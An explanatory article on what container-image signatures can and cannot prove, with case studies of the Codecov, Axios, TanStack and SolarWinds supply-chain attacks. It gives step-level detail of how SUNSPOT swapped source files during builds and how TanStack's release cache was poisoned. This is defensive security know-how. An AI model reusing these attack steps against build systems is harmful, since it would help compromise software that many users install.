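# What signature verification cannot stop: compromised builders and maliciously authored signed code

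## What a signature on a container image proves

Code signing attaches a cryptographic value to software so that recipients can check who released it and whether anyone has altered it since. Operating systems have long relied on it. Windows, macOS, iOS and Android all use signatures to establish where a program came from, according to GitHub's *Where does your software (really) come from?* (2024). Organisations with large computing clusters have extended the practice to container images. A container image is a packaged file system containing a program and everything it needs to run, which a cluster starts as a job. Under a signed-image rule, the cluster starts only images that carry a valid signature from an approved identity.

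AI labs have good reason to require signed images, since jobs on their clusters can often read model weights and training data. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes how the company runs its research workloads on Kubernetes, an open-source system that schedules containers across many machines, and uses admission policies to limit each container's privileges and network access. Admission policies can also enforce a signed-image requirement.

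A valid signature on a container image shows that the holder of a particular key or identity signed those exact bytes. To conclude that the code is harmless, a lab has to make five assumptions, and signed evidence of any kind is relevant to only four of them.

### One image, from commit to registry

In a hypothetical case, a researcher rewrites the program that feeds training data to a model and wants to run the new version on the cluster. She saves the change as a commit, a snapshot of the source code, in the lab's repository. A colleague reads and approves the change. The approved commit then goes to the builder, the system that turns source code and dependencies (other people's packages that the program uses) into an image.

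SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades build platforms and source control, and its model of a build applies to container images. A person or an automatic trigger starts the build and passes in parameters, such as which repository and commit to use. The builder's control plane, the part that schedules builds and signs records, reads the parameters, fetches a first batch of dependencies and sets up an environment. The build steps run inside that environment and produce the image. Whoever requested the build controls those steps, which can do anything, including downloading more packages. On platforms with higher grades, the control plane also issues a signed record of the build.

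Then comes the signing. A tool runs the image through a hash function such as SHA-256 and gets a digest, a string of 64 letters and digits. Change one byte of the image and the digest changes. The signer holds a private key, which stays secret, and hands out the matching public key. Two operations follow:

signature = Sign(private key, digest)

Verify(public key, digest, signature) = true or false

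A result of "true" ties the key to this one image, because nobody can feasibly produce a passing signature without the private key or construct a second image with the same digest. Verify's three inputs do not include the source code, the builder or the reviewer, so it also returns "true" for a harmful image signed with the right key.

The builder uploads the image and its signature to a registry, the server from which the cluster downloads images. People usually refer to an image there by a tag, such as "data-loader:v42". Kubernetes' *Images* explains that someone can move a tag to a different image, while a digest always identifies the same content. Checking a tagged image therefore means little unless the cluster runs the digest it checked.

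### Long-lived keys and short-lived identities

Traditionally, the lab generates one key pair, stores the private key securely and copies the public key into the cluster's configuration. Sigstore's *Overview* lists the problems with this: users have to find out whose key it is, the signer has to protect the private key from loss or theft for years, and after a theft everyone needs a new public key from a source they trust.

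Sigstore, an open-source project with backing from Google, Red Hat, GitHub and others, replaces the durable key with a durable identity. For the researcher's image it works roughly like this:

1. An identity provider, a service such as Google or GitHub that vouches for accounts, gives the builder a token with the builder's identity in it. The identity can be a person's e-mail address, but for an automated build it is usually the name of a workflow, the script that ran the build.
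2. The signing tool makes a fresh key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a short-lived certificate that binds the identity to the public key.
3. The tool signs the digest and throws the private key away.
4. Rekor, an append-only log, stores the digest, the signature and the certificate.

The verifier must check that the signature is valid under the public key in the certificate, that the certificate contains the expected identity and traces back to Sigstore's root keys, and that the log contains the signature's entry. The log's timestamp also lets the verifier confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

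With keyless signing, the signer relies on an account instead of a secret that an attacker could copy from a disk and use for years. Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient "proof of ownership" of an identity, according to Sigstore's *Security model*, so an attacker can sign with a stolen account as well as with a stolen key. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a thief with one account can sign any software that the account may sign, an intruder at the identity provider can do this for every account there, and an intruder at Fulcio can do it for anyone. The real owner can discover the misuse afterwards in the logs, but only by watching them, because Fulcio does not monitor its own log.

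According to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, private repositories use a separate Sigstore instance that has no transparency log. A company that keeps its code private, as most AI labs do, would have to run its own log to regain that means of detection.

### What the cluster compares at admission

The researcher now asks the cluster to start her job. Kubernetes first checks who she is and whether she may make the request. In the next stage, called admission, Kubernetes' documentation says that pieces of code called admission controllers intercept the request before the cluster stores it. Some can modify the request, and others can only accept or refuse it. If any controller refuses the request, the job does not start.

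An admission check for signatures is one such controller. Sigstore publishes one and describes its logic in *Kubernetes Policy Controller*. An administrator writes policies, each with a pattern for image names and a list of authorities. An authority is either a public key or an identity together with the provider that vouches for it. The controller turns the image's tag into a digest and finds every policy whose pattern matches. It admits the image if it finds a signature from at least one authority in every matching policy. In a demonstration from Kyverno, another policy tool for Kubernetes, the cluster starts a signed test image and pins the job to its digest, but refuses the unsigned version with the error "signature not found".

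The cluster compares names, digests, keys and identities. Sigstore's controller can also read some of the image's configuration, such as which user account the program runs under, but it does not examine what the program does.

Signature verification depends on its settings as much as on the cryptography. By default, Sigstore's controller checks only namespaces (partitions of a cluster) whose administrators have opted in. A policy can also admit every image from a given registry unsigned, which is useful for components that nobody signs. Kubernetes has its own hook for image policies, but it is off by default, can be set to admit images when the policy server fails, and ignores images that a job mounts as storage volumes. The list of approved identities can also be too broad. One sample entry in Sigstore's documentation is evidently meant to cover every workflow in every repository of a company.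 An entry that broad lets any employee who can add a workflow anywhere in the company get an image signed by an approved identity.

### Attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as how a builder made it or whether someone reviewed it. A bare signature includes no such statement. Build provenance, the most common kind of attestation, names the builder, the source revision and the parameters used to build an image. GitHub's version records the workflow, the repository, the commit and the event that triggered the build.

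An attestation helps only if someone checks it properly. In Sigstore's controller, an administrator can require that an image carry build provenance and can optionally set conditions on the provenance, such as a particular source repository. Without those conditions, the controller confirms only that an approved identity signed some provenance for the image, whatever the provenance contains.

### The five premises

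A valid signature implies harmless code only if all of these hold:

1. The bytes are unchanged since signing.
2. Only the authorised signer used the key or identity.
3. The builder turned the stated source and dependencies into these bytes and added nothing.
4. The source contains only changes that went through the organisation's approval process.
5. The approved changes are harmless.

If one of these premises is false, the image may still be harmless, but the signature is no longer evidence that it is. Different evidence supports different premises, and the evidence for one can be valid even when another is false.

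| Premise | Evidence that supports it | How the premise can fail while the evidence still looks right |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unchanged bytes | The signature, checked against the digest | It cannot, short of a break in the cryptography |
| 2. Authorised signer | Safeguards on keys and accounts; signing logs that somebody monitors | A thief signs with the real key or account |
| 3. Faithful build | Build provenance | Hostile code runs inside the genuine builder |
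| 4. Approved source | Source attestation | Someone with administrative rights bypasses the process, or an attacker controls the system that issues the attestation |
| 5. Harmless changes | Human review and testing | The reviewer misses the harm, or takes part in it |

A source attestation is a signed statement about how a commit came into the repository. In their account of a May 2026 attack on the npm registry, SLSA's maintainers say it records details such as whether branch protections were active, whether the change met the review requirements, and which identities took part. If a cluster requires source attestations as well as build provenance, an attacker who has got into the repository must also satisfy the review rules.

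The same account gives reason to doubt the third premise. The attackers ran their own code inside a legitimate publishing pipeline, so the provenance on the malicious packages correctly named the repository, workflow and builder.

The rows of the table depend on each other more than the table shows. Provenance and source attestations are themselves signed statements, so each needs its own version of premises 1 and 2. An attacker who obtains the key a builder uses to sign its records can write whatever provenance the cluster's policy requires, and can pass off any image as built from an approved commit.

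The researcher's image contains packages by strangers, and each package had its own authors, keys and builder, so all five premises apply again to each one. SLSA grades an artifact separately from its dependencies. Its maintainers explain that if a grade required the same grade of every dependency, every project would have to wait for work to start on its most distant dependencies. A high grade on the image therefore implies nothing about the packages in it. SLSA's maintainers give the example of event-stream, a JavaScript package compromised through an innocuous dependency. An attacker who controlled that dependency published a malicious version of it without any matching change to its source code.

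No signed statement proves premise 5. Suppose the reviewer signs a note that reads "I have checked this change and it is safe." The cluster can verify that the reviewer signed the note, but whether the change is safe depends on the reviewer's judgement and honesty, which the signature doesn't prove. Harm also depends on how a program is used, not only on its bytes. A program that copies model weights to another machine can have the same digest whether an administrator runs it as a scheduled backup or someone else uses it to steal the weights by sending them to a server outside the lab. *Build provenance for all package registries*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, puts attempts to determine people's intent outside the scope of build provenance.

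### Origin, integrity, provenance and benign content

Much of the confusion about signing comes from treating four properties as one. Origin is who released the image. Integrity is whether its bytes have changed since release. Provenance is which source and build process produced those bytes, and benign content is whether the program is harmless.

An image can have the right origin but lack integrity. For example, the lab's builder produced the data-loading image, but an intruder with write access to the registry later added a file to it. The signature check catches this because the altered image has a new digest, so the old signature is not valid for it.

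An image can have integrity without provenance. Suppose an engineer builds an image on a laptop, from code that never reached the repository, and signs it with an approved key. The image is unchanged since signing and Verify returns "true", but nobody can trace it to any source. SLSA's maintainers cite a real case of mismatched source, the browser extension The Great Suspender, in which an attacker released a version that was not built from the purported code.

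Provenance can be accurate even when the code is malicious. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. Full provenance for a build of that code would have correctly named the repository and commit. SLSA's maintainers suggest that two-party review, which requires a second trusted person to approve each change, could have caught the malicious commit. That remedy falls under premise 4, and its effectiveness depends on how carefully the second person reads the change.

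The organisations that run these systems acknowledge that verification does not prove that code is safe. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code", but gives users a link to source code and build instructions that they can audit. Sigstore's threat model states that a verified signature does not guarantee that the artifact is "good", or even that the signer should have signed it. GitHub attaches a similar warning to its attestations. *Security model and considerations*, published by PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, gives an example in which an attestation can prove that a package came unmodified from a given repository, but the user still has to decide whether to trust the people who control that repository.

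SLSA's maintainers draw a slightly different boundary. They write that the specification does not address organisations that set out to produce malicious software, though it can reduce the risk from insiders at an organisation the user already trusts. An AI lab that signs its own images is on the favourable side of this boundary because it is both producer and user, and can set the approval process that premise 4 refers to. This helps the lab less against an insider who has a legitimate right to commit code and uses it to do harm. Such a person can go through the approval process like everyone else, and the lab's builder will then build and sign the result as it should.

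## Tampering after the build and theft of signing keys

Most attackers cannot get a change approved in their target's repository. Some instead replace a finished file before it reaches the user, which breaks premise 1. Others steal a signing key, or an account that can sign, and release their own files, which breaks premise 2. Signature verification catches a replaced file if somebody checks the signature. It does not catch a file signed with a stolen key until the owner notices the theft and verifiers stop accepting the key.

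### The altered Codecov script

Codecov sells a service that measures how much of a program's code its tests exercise. In 2021, many customers uploaded their results with a script called the Bash Uploader, which they ran in continuous integration (CI), the automated jobs that build and test each code change. A typical job downloaded the current script from Codecov's website and ran it immediately.

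Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) traces the attack to a Docker image that the company published for customers who host the service themselves. Docker images are built in layers, so if one build step copies in a secret and a later step deletes it, the earlier layer still contains the secret and anyone who downloads the image can extract it. An intermediate layer of Codecov's image contained a key to the company's Google Cloud Storage. The attacker extracted the key and used it to overwrite the Bash Uploader in the location from which customers downloaded it. Signing the Docker image would not have prevented this, because the leaked key was part of the genuine image.

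The attacker added one line that, according to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), sent the address of the customer's repository and all of the job's environment variables to an outside server. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and CI systems commonly use them to pass passwords and keys to a job. The line timed out after half a second and always reported success, so a failed transfer could not break a customer's build and draw attention.

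The alterations began on 31 January 2021, a date that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also gives in its alert *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021). Codecov counted 108 separate periods before 1 April in which the script was malicious. Its add-ons for GitHub, CircleCI and Bitrise ran the same script, so they also delivered the malicious line. Codecov's customers at the time included Atlassian, GoDaddy and the Washington Post, according to The Record's *Codecov discloses 2.5-month-long supply chain attack*.

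On the morning of 1 April, a customer found that the SHA-256 hash of the script it had downloaded did not match the one Codecov published on GitHub. The customer told Codecov, which removed the line and began an investigation.

The hash comparison worked because the attacker controlled the storage but not the GitHub page. Anyone could have made it two months earlier. Codecov had always offered a way to check the hash, but it admitted in its post-mortem that it had not properly documented how. It told customers that the incident might not affect them if they had compared hashes before running the script. Because the malicious line was present only some of the time, a customer had to compare hashes on every run to be safe.

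Codecov did not sign the Bash Uploader, the script the attacker altered, and the post-mortem lists signing it as future work. A signature would have made checking easier, since customers would have needed Codecov's public key once instead of a new hash for each version. The attacker's storage key could not have produced a valid signature, so verification would have stopped this attack if Codecov had kept its signing key somewhere else and customers had run the check.

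Codecov differs in kind from SolarWinds and xz-utils, although people often cite the three together, because users who checked the Codecov script would have found a mismatch. At SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, intruders altered the product inside the company's build system, and the company signed the result. In xz-utils, a compression tool, a trusted maintainer put the backdoor into the release. The signatures in both cases were valid, so checking them would not have exposed the attacks.

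Published catalogues classify the Codecov attack differently. SLSA puts it under artifact publication, the step after the build, and puts SolarWinds under the build itself. *Compromise of Codecov Bash Uploader tool*, an entry by the cloud-industry security group CNCF TAG Security, calls it a compromise of source code. SLSA's classification fits the facts better, because the attacker changed only the copy in storage and the hash on GitHub was still correct. Nesbitt (2026), who writes about package management, likewise describes a file modified after CI produced it in *Signing is for the bad days*, and points out that in-toto would have caught the change. With in-toto, each step of a pipeline signs a record of its inputs and outputs, and a project can require that the files it distributes match the files CI produced.

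A signed-image rule would not have protected a lab in the position of Codecov's customers. The rule covers only the image that the cluster starts. If a job in that image downloads and runs a script, the image's digest does not cover the script, so the rule does not check it. The lab would have to verify the script separately or build a verified copy into the image.

The same weakness more recently affected Notepad++, a text editor. Attackers got into a server at the project's hosting provider and redirected some users' update requests to malicious installers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Notepad++ Update Hijacking Linked to Hosting Provider Compromise* traces the attack to the project's shared hosting and finds no flaw in the editor's code. According to eSecurity Planet's *Notepad++ Update Servers Hijacked in Targeted Supply Chain Attack*, the attack succeeded because older versions of the updater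 did not strictly check the installer's signature and certificate.

### How many package managers check

A builder downloads most of an image's contents with package managers, programs that fetch and install other people's code. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect that the server had tampered with a package.

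Each test ran in a container with the latest version of one package manager and a small sample project. Ryan routed the container's network traffic through a proxy that impersonated the package server and inserted malicious code into the downloads. The container accepted the proxy's encryption certificate, so the connection looked genuine. An attack succeeded if the sample project ran the inserted code. Ryan assumed that the attacker controlled every web-facing server but no private signing key, so the tests checked premise 1 while premise 2 held.

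Ryan ran each project with and without a lockfile, a file that lists the exact version of every dependency and often its hash. The package managers behaved as follows with default commands:

| Result | Number | Package managers |
|---|---|---|
| Checked every package | 2 | Go, vcpkg |
| Checked if the project had a lockfile | 9 | Bun, Bundler, Cargo, npm, pnpm, Poetry, SwiftPM, uv, Yarn |
| Checked with a lockfile and extra steps by the developer | 5 | Conda, Gradle, Pip, NuGet, Pub |
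| Did not check against a lockfile, or had none to check | 9 | CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, cpanminus, Gem, Maven, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, R |

Support for signatures was worse, and only Go verified them by default. Six other package managers could verify them after configuration, nine had missing or incomplete verification code, and the remaining nine had no signatures to verify.

These figures describe what a developer gets by following a quick-start guide, and a careful organisation can do better. For example, pip, the standard installer for Python, can refuse any file whose hash the project has not recorded. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026) recommends recording hashes because a version number alone does not determine exactly which bytes are downloaded. PyPI lets a project add files to a release for up to 14 days, and GitHub lets people change what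 a tag refers to. Recorded hashes would protect even against a break-in at PyPI or GitHub.

However, a hash in a lockfile protects only against changes made after the developer created the lockfile. Nesbitt stresses that it cannot show whether the original bytes were the right ones. If a lab's builder installs a tampered package without checking it, the builder copies the package into the image, and the lab's signature then covers the attacker's code too.

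The checking code can also be faulty. In November 2026, Podman's developers fixed a flaw that let malicious images bypass the container program's digest and signature validation (Nesbitt, 2026, *This Week in Package Management*). A tool with such a flaw can accept an altered image even if the signature scheme is sound.

### From a stolen variable to a signing key

The Codecov attack broke premise 1 for Codecov's customers and premise 2 for the customers of at least one of those companies, HashiCorp, which makes the cloud infrastructure tool Terraform. For each release, HashiCorp published a file of SHA-256 hashes and signed it with a private key. The key was in an environment variable in CI jobs that ran the Bash Uploader. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) reports that the incident exposed the key, though the company found no sign that anybody had used it.

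HashiCorp read Codecov's disclosure on 15 April. By 22 April it had revoked the old key, published a new one and re-signed most of its existing releases after checking them against logs, storage records and known good copies. On 26 April it released new versions of Terraform, because Terraform automatically verifies the plug-ins it downloads and the old versions used the old key to do so. The Codecov alterations began on 31 January, so a thief could have had a working signing key for more than eleven weeks.

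A thief who copies a private signing key can use it on any computer for as long as verifiers accept it. The owner still has the key, so nothing appears to be missing. The thief also needs a way to get the signed file to victims, such as a fake download page. On a lab's cluster, that means write access to a registry the cluster uses, plus either permission to start a job or a researcher who unknowingly starts the image. An employee may already have both the write access and the permission to start jobs, and could then use a stolen key to get around code review.

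Criminals and spies have signed malware with stolen certificates for years. The *Subvert Trust Controls* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking methods, lists many groups, including Darkhotel, which signed backdoors this way.

Attackers can also obtain certificates in a company's name without breaching that company. On 2 April 2026, according to SANS, a security-training organisation, an attacker opened a chat with customer support at DigiCert, a large certificate authority, and sent a ZIP file disguised as a screenshot. Malware in the file gave the attacker access to codes that customers use to collect their certificates. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* reports that DigiCert revoked 60 code-signing certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker. DigiCert's own investigation found 16 of the 27, and the company learned of the other 11 from outsiders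 who had come across malware signed with them.

### Axios in OpenAI's signing workflow

On 31 March 2026, malicious code ran inside the process that signs OpenAI's Mac applications. It arrived through Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for sending web requests, after attackers deceived the library's lead maintainer. According to the maintainer's account, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a public security mailing list, the attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles, and set up a video meeting. During the meeting, a message appeared saying that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The supposed update gave the attackers remote control of the computer and access to the maintainer's npm credentials. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare*, from the unrelated news site Axios, notes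 that Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group.

The attackers published Axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC with a malicious dependency added, and a second bad version about 40 minutes later. When users filed reports, the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

A check for a missing attestation could have caught the bad releases. Endor Labs, a security company, found that genuine 1.x releases came from an automated workflow with a verified identity, whereas the attackers published 1.14.1 by hand with a stolen token and no matching commit in the repository. The malicious versions therefore had no provenance, but npm had no rule that rejected releases without it (VentureBeat, 2026). npm's own signatures didn't help either, because a registry signs whatever it receives, so an upload with a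 stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

During those three hours, a workflow that OpenAI used to sign Mac applications downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser. It also had the credentials for notarization, a malware scan by Apple that Mac software normally has to pass. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) gives the root cause as a misconfiguration in the workflow, which referred to a third-party component by a movable tag instead of a specific commit hash. The workflow also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes an installer refuse very new packages.

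OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate. It cited when the malicious code ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps, and other mitigating factors it did not list. This suggests that the code ran before the certificate was there to steal. If so, a different order of steps might have exposed the key. OpenAI still treated the certificate as stolen. It hired a forensics firm, signed new builds with a new certificate, and arranged with Apple to block new notarizations under the old one. It also reviewed every past notarization and found nothing unexpected.

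### Signing certificates in OpenAI's repositories

OpenAI revoked the old Mac certificate on 8 May, as planned. Five days later it announced that it would have to replace its signing certificates again. Attackers had published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript packages, through the project's own build pipeline, and the malware had reached two OpenAI employees' devices.

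According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers used those devices to access a few internal source code repositories that the two employees could read, and took what OpenAI calls limited credential material. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products and, according to the company's answers to users, Android. OpenAI did not specify whether the stolen material included the certificates. It replaced all of them, re-signed its applications and told Mac users to update by 12 June, when it would revoke the old certificate. It found no malicious software signed in its name.

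OpenAI had been phasing in new defences since the Axios incident, including a minimum release age and better protection for credentials in its build pipelines. The two devices did not yet have the settings that would have prevented the download.

In the Axios incident, code running in the same job had access to the certificate, and in the TanStack incident, ordinary employees' accounts could read the places where the certificates were stored. If a signing key is in a repository, an attacker can get it by compromising any laptop with access to that repository. Both incidents involved keys for consumer applications, but a key for container images would be exposed in the same way if a lab stored it in a build job or a repository.

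### What revocation and notarization limit

Rotating a stolen signing key gives the owner a new one, but the thief can keep using the old one until verifiers stop accepting it, which requires revocation. Mac certificates expire after five years. Apple's *Developer ID* explains that ordinary applications signed while a certificate was valid continue to install and run after it expires, but applications signed with a revoked certificate cannot install or launch. Revocation therefore disables the owner's genuine software along with the thief's.

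OpenAI did not revoke its certificate for more than five weeks after the Axios malware ran, because immediate revocation could have blocked users from installing genuine applications. The delay gave them time to update. HashiCorp made a similar choice in 2023 after a breach at CircleCI, the CI service it used. *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023) scheduled a replacement for the company's Linux packaging key on 23 January and revocation of the old key on 24 April. HashiCorp had found no unauthorised access to its own systems.

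DigiCert could act faster, revoking the certificates within 24 hours of discovering that they were compromised. SANS reports that it set the revocation date back to the day of issue, which invalidates every signature made with those certificates. A company that has signed years of genuine releases with one key cannot do this without invalidating those releases too.

In OpenAI's case, notarization covered most of the gap. Apple's notary service scans submitted software for malicious content and issues a ticket, which macOS looks for when a user first runs the program. Once Apple had blocked new notarizations, a thief with the certificate could still have signed a fake ChatGPT, but macOS would have refused to run it by default. A user can override that refusal, however, and MITRE's catalogue includes a group that ran signed but un-notarized malware on Macs. The scan is also automated, with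 no human review, according to the Free Pascal wiki's *Notarization for macOS 10.14.5+*. Before the block, a thief who had also taken OpenAI's notarization credentials could have submitted malware and hoped that the scan missed it. Apple keeps a record of notarizations, so OpenAI could check for misuse.

Clusters have no notary by default, but an administrator can get a similar effect by requiring two signatures. With Sigstore's admission controller, the administrator could write two policies for the same images, each naming a different signer, so that one stolen key would not be enough to get an image admitted. The keys would have to be kept in separate systems, or a single break-in could expose both.

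Revocation protects only the verifiers that receive it. In October 2026 researchers disclosed that eMudhra, a certificate authority, had generated eight of its certificates in a way that let anyone recover the private keys. Browsers blocked the certificates through their revocation lists. Tools that carry their own copy of the list of trusted authorities needed new releases, and dozens of package managers and other projects published them that week (Nesbitt 2026, *This Week in Package Management*).

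A lab is better placed because it controls its own verifiers. It can delete a stolen key from the admission policy in minutes, and the cluster will then refuse new images signed with that key. Images that are already running will stay up because the cluster checks signatures only at startup, so the lab would also have to find and stop any suspicious jobs. Deleting the key also blocks every genuine image signed with it. To re-sign those images safely, the lab needs a record of the digests it signed that the thief could not have edited. Without one, it might sign the thief's image too.

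### Keeping keys out of build jobs

A build job runs a lot of code that nobody at the lab wrote, and any of it can read the job's environment variables and files. If the signing key is among them, one malicious dependency can copy it. Codecov's script copied environment variables this way, and in OpenAI's Axios incident a malicious dependency came close to copying a certificate. The remedy is to sign in a separate environment. SLSA's *Producing artifacts* requires build platforms at its highest build level to do this with the key that signs provenance. The platform must store the key where only its own service account can use it, and the environment that runs the user's build steps must have no access to it.

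A build job can pass its image to a separate service, which computes the digest, signs it and returns the signature. The conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* present one such design, in which the platform's backend signs with a short-lived token that the build job never receives. Malware in the job could still tamper with that one image, but it could not steal a key, so the attacker could not sign anything later or on another computer.

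Keyless signing also removes the long-lived key, but where signing happens still matters. If the job holds the token that proves its identity, malicious code in the job can request a certificate and sign with it until the token expires. The attacker has only minutes to do this, and the public log records it.

The verifier also needs a trustworthy list of approved signers, and somebody has to be able to change that list. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software repositories that Nesbitt describes, divides this power among several keys. A "root" key, kept offline and used about once a year, approves the other keys. A "targets" key signs the list of files and their hashes, and a "snapshot" key signs the current version of that list. Only a "timestamp" key has to be online all the time, and it can only confirm that the current snapshot is fresh. An attacker who steals this key from the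 server cannot add a file or approve a new key, and cannot bring back an old, vulnerable version, because the snapshot's version number can only go up.

A lab that builds hundreds of images a day could hardly fetch a key from a safe for each one. It could use an offline key for the list of approved signers, which changes rarely, and a signing service for the images. Steindler's *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* describes key protection, distribution and rotation as persistent problems, and notes that several registries are moving from long-lived keys to attestations from the build system. After its incident, Codecov found that few tools recorded when a key was created, where the company used it and how to revoke it, so it built one.

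A signing service signs whatever the job sends it. If malicious code changes the image before it is sent, the service will put the lab's genuine signature on the altered image, and the attacker never needs the key.

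## Compromised build systems: SolarWinds and TanStack

The attacks on SolarWinds in 2020 and TanStack in May 2026 took place inside the victims' own release systems and produced malicious files with valid signatures. Premise 3 was false in both cases because the released files contained code that the stated source did not.

### How SUNSPOT altered Orion

SolarWinds sells Orion, a platform that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. To insert a backdoor into Orion's updates, the intruders wrote a separate program, SUNSPOT, and installed it on a build server. Investigators later named the backdoor SUNBURST. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the security companies that helped SolarWinds investigate, explains how the program worked.

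Orion's source code is a large set of text files, which a compiler turns into a program. On the build server, a Microsoft tool called MsBuild ran the compiler. SUNSPOT took these steps:

1. It started whenever the server booted, through a scheduled task, and gave itself debugging privileges, which let a program read the memory of other programs.
2. Every second, it went through the list of running programs looking for MsBuild.
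3. When it found MsBuild, it read the tool's command line from memory to see whether the project was Orion.
4. If so, it computed the MD5 hash of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and compared it with a stored value. It also decrypted its own malicious version of the file and checked that hash. If either hash was wrong, it left the build alone.
5. It saved a copy of the original file and moved the malicious version into its place before the compiler read it.
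6. It waited for MsBuild to finish, put the original back and deleted the copy.

The hash checks protected the intruders from discovery. Without them, SUNSPOT would have replaced InventoryManager.cs even after SolarWinds' developers had edited it. The malicious version, written to fit the old file, might then have clashed with the rest of the code and broken the build, and somebody would have looked for the cause. But the checks also meant that any edit to that file would have kept the backdoor out of later builds until the intruders updated SUNSPOT.

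CrowdStrike also found that the malicious code switched off compiler warnings around itself, so that none of its lines would appear in the build logs. The operators could tell SUNSPOT to quit by creating a particular marker in Windows, and it would finish any swap in progress first. Killing it during a build could have left a half-altered source tree and a puzzling error for the developers.

### A clean repository and a valid signature

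SolarWinds' source repository never contained the backdoor. SUNSPOT changed InventoryManager.cs only in the build server's working copy, and only while a build was running. Reading the repository, comparing it with the server's files between builds, or comparing hashes of the source from before and after a build would not have revealed the change.

SolarWinds signed Orion's components after compiling them, including the one with the backdoor, SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll. Nobody changed that file after signing, and SolarWinds signed it with its own key, so premises 1 and 2 held.

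SolarWinds reconstructed the operation in an update it published in January 2021, and gave the dates of the affected releases in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | Earliest suspicious activity that SolarWinds had found on its systems |
| October 2019 | An Orion release contains small changes, apparently a test of whether the intruders could insert code |
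| 20 February 2020 | The intruders begin inserting SUNBURST; the copy of SUNSPOT that CrowdStrike examined has a build timestamp from the same day |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases Orion updates that contain the backdoor |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove their code from the build environment |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of SUNBURST |

The intruders seem to have been patient. Their October test confirmed that they could change a release, and they then waited about four months before making a harmful change.

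In the filing, dated 14 December 2020, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. In May 2021 it said the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. The White House had given a similar figure in February, of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The numbers differ because SUNBURST's operators chose which networks to enter, not because customers' checks stopped the backdoor. After installation, SUNBURST lay dormant for up to two weeks and then contacted the operators. The other customers had the same signed backdoor but were of less interest to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which the US government named in April 2021 as responsible for the operation.

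### A poisoned cache at TanStack

TanStack's maintainers develop their packages on GitHub and release them with GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. They used npm's trusted publishing, under which npm accepts packages from a named workflow rather than from whoever holds a stored key. The workflow proves its identity with a short-lived token, the same kind that keyless signing uses. The release job therefore had no long-lived npm key to steal.

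The attacker began with a pull request. Anyone can copy a public repository, which creates a fork, then change the copy and ask the project to accept the changes. GitHub normally holds back automated jobs on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them. One TanStack workflow that measured package sizes after a change used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which skips that approval and runs the job in the security context of the project's own repository. The trigger is suitable for tasks that do not run the newcomer's code, such as adding labels, but TanStack's workflow downloaded and built that code.

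TanStack's *Postmortem* reports that on 10 May the attacker created a fork and gave it an unrelated name so that a search for forks of the project would miss it. On the morning of 11 May (all times are UTC), the attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build". At 11:11 the attacker added a commit under a made-up author name, "claude", containing a script of about 30,000 lines. The size-measuring job ran the script. At 11:31 the attacker removed all changes from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch.

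To save time, TanStack's workflows kept downloaded packages in a cache that GitHub stores between runs. Each cache entry's key came from a hash of the project's public lockfile, so the attacker could work out which key the release workflow would look for. The script put malicious files among the packages, and GitHub saved them under that key when the job ended at 11:29.

The workflow's author had foreseen part of this danger and intended the job that ran outside code to have read-only permissions. Those permissions do not cover the cache, because the job saves it with a separate internal token. GitHub also shares one cache between such jobs and jobs on the project's main branch. The researcher Adnan Khan had described this type of attack in 2024.

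At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated CSS fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache, and its build steps ran the attacker's files. These found the process that GitHub uses to run jobs, read its memory to get the token that proved the workflow's identity, and used the token to publish packages directly to npm. The workflow skipped its own publishing step because the project's tests had failed, but the attacker's code did not need that step. Another merge a minute later started a second run, and the same thing happened.

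The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each, in about six minutes, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). The attacker had not changed the release workflow. The packages stole cloud, Kubernetes, GitHub and npm credentials and SSH keys from any machine that installed them, then looked up which other packages the victim maintained and republished those with the same malware. The worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Besides the two OpenAI devices, it reached Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, where investigators found no evidence of tampering with code delivered to users.

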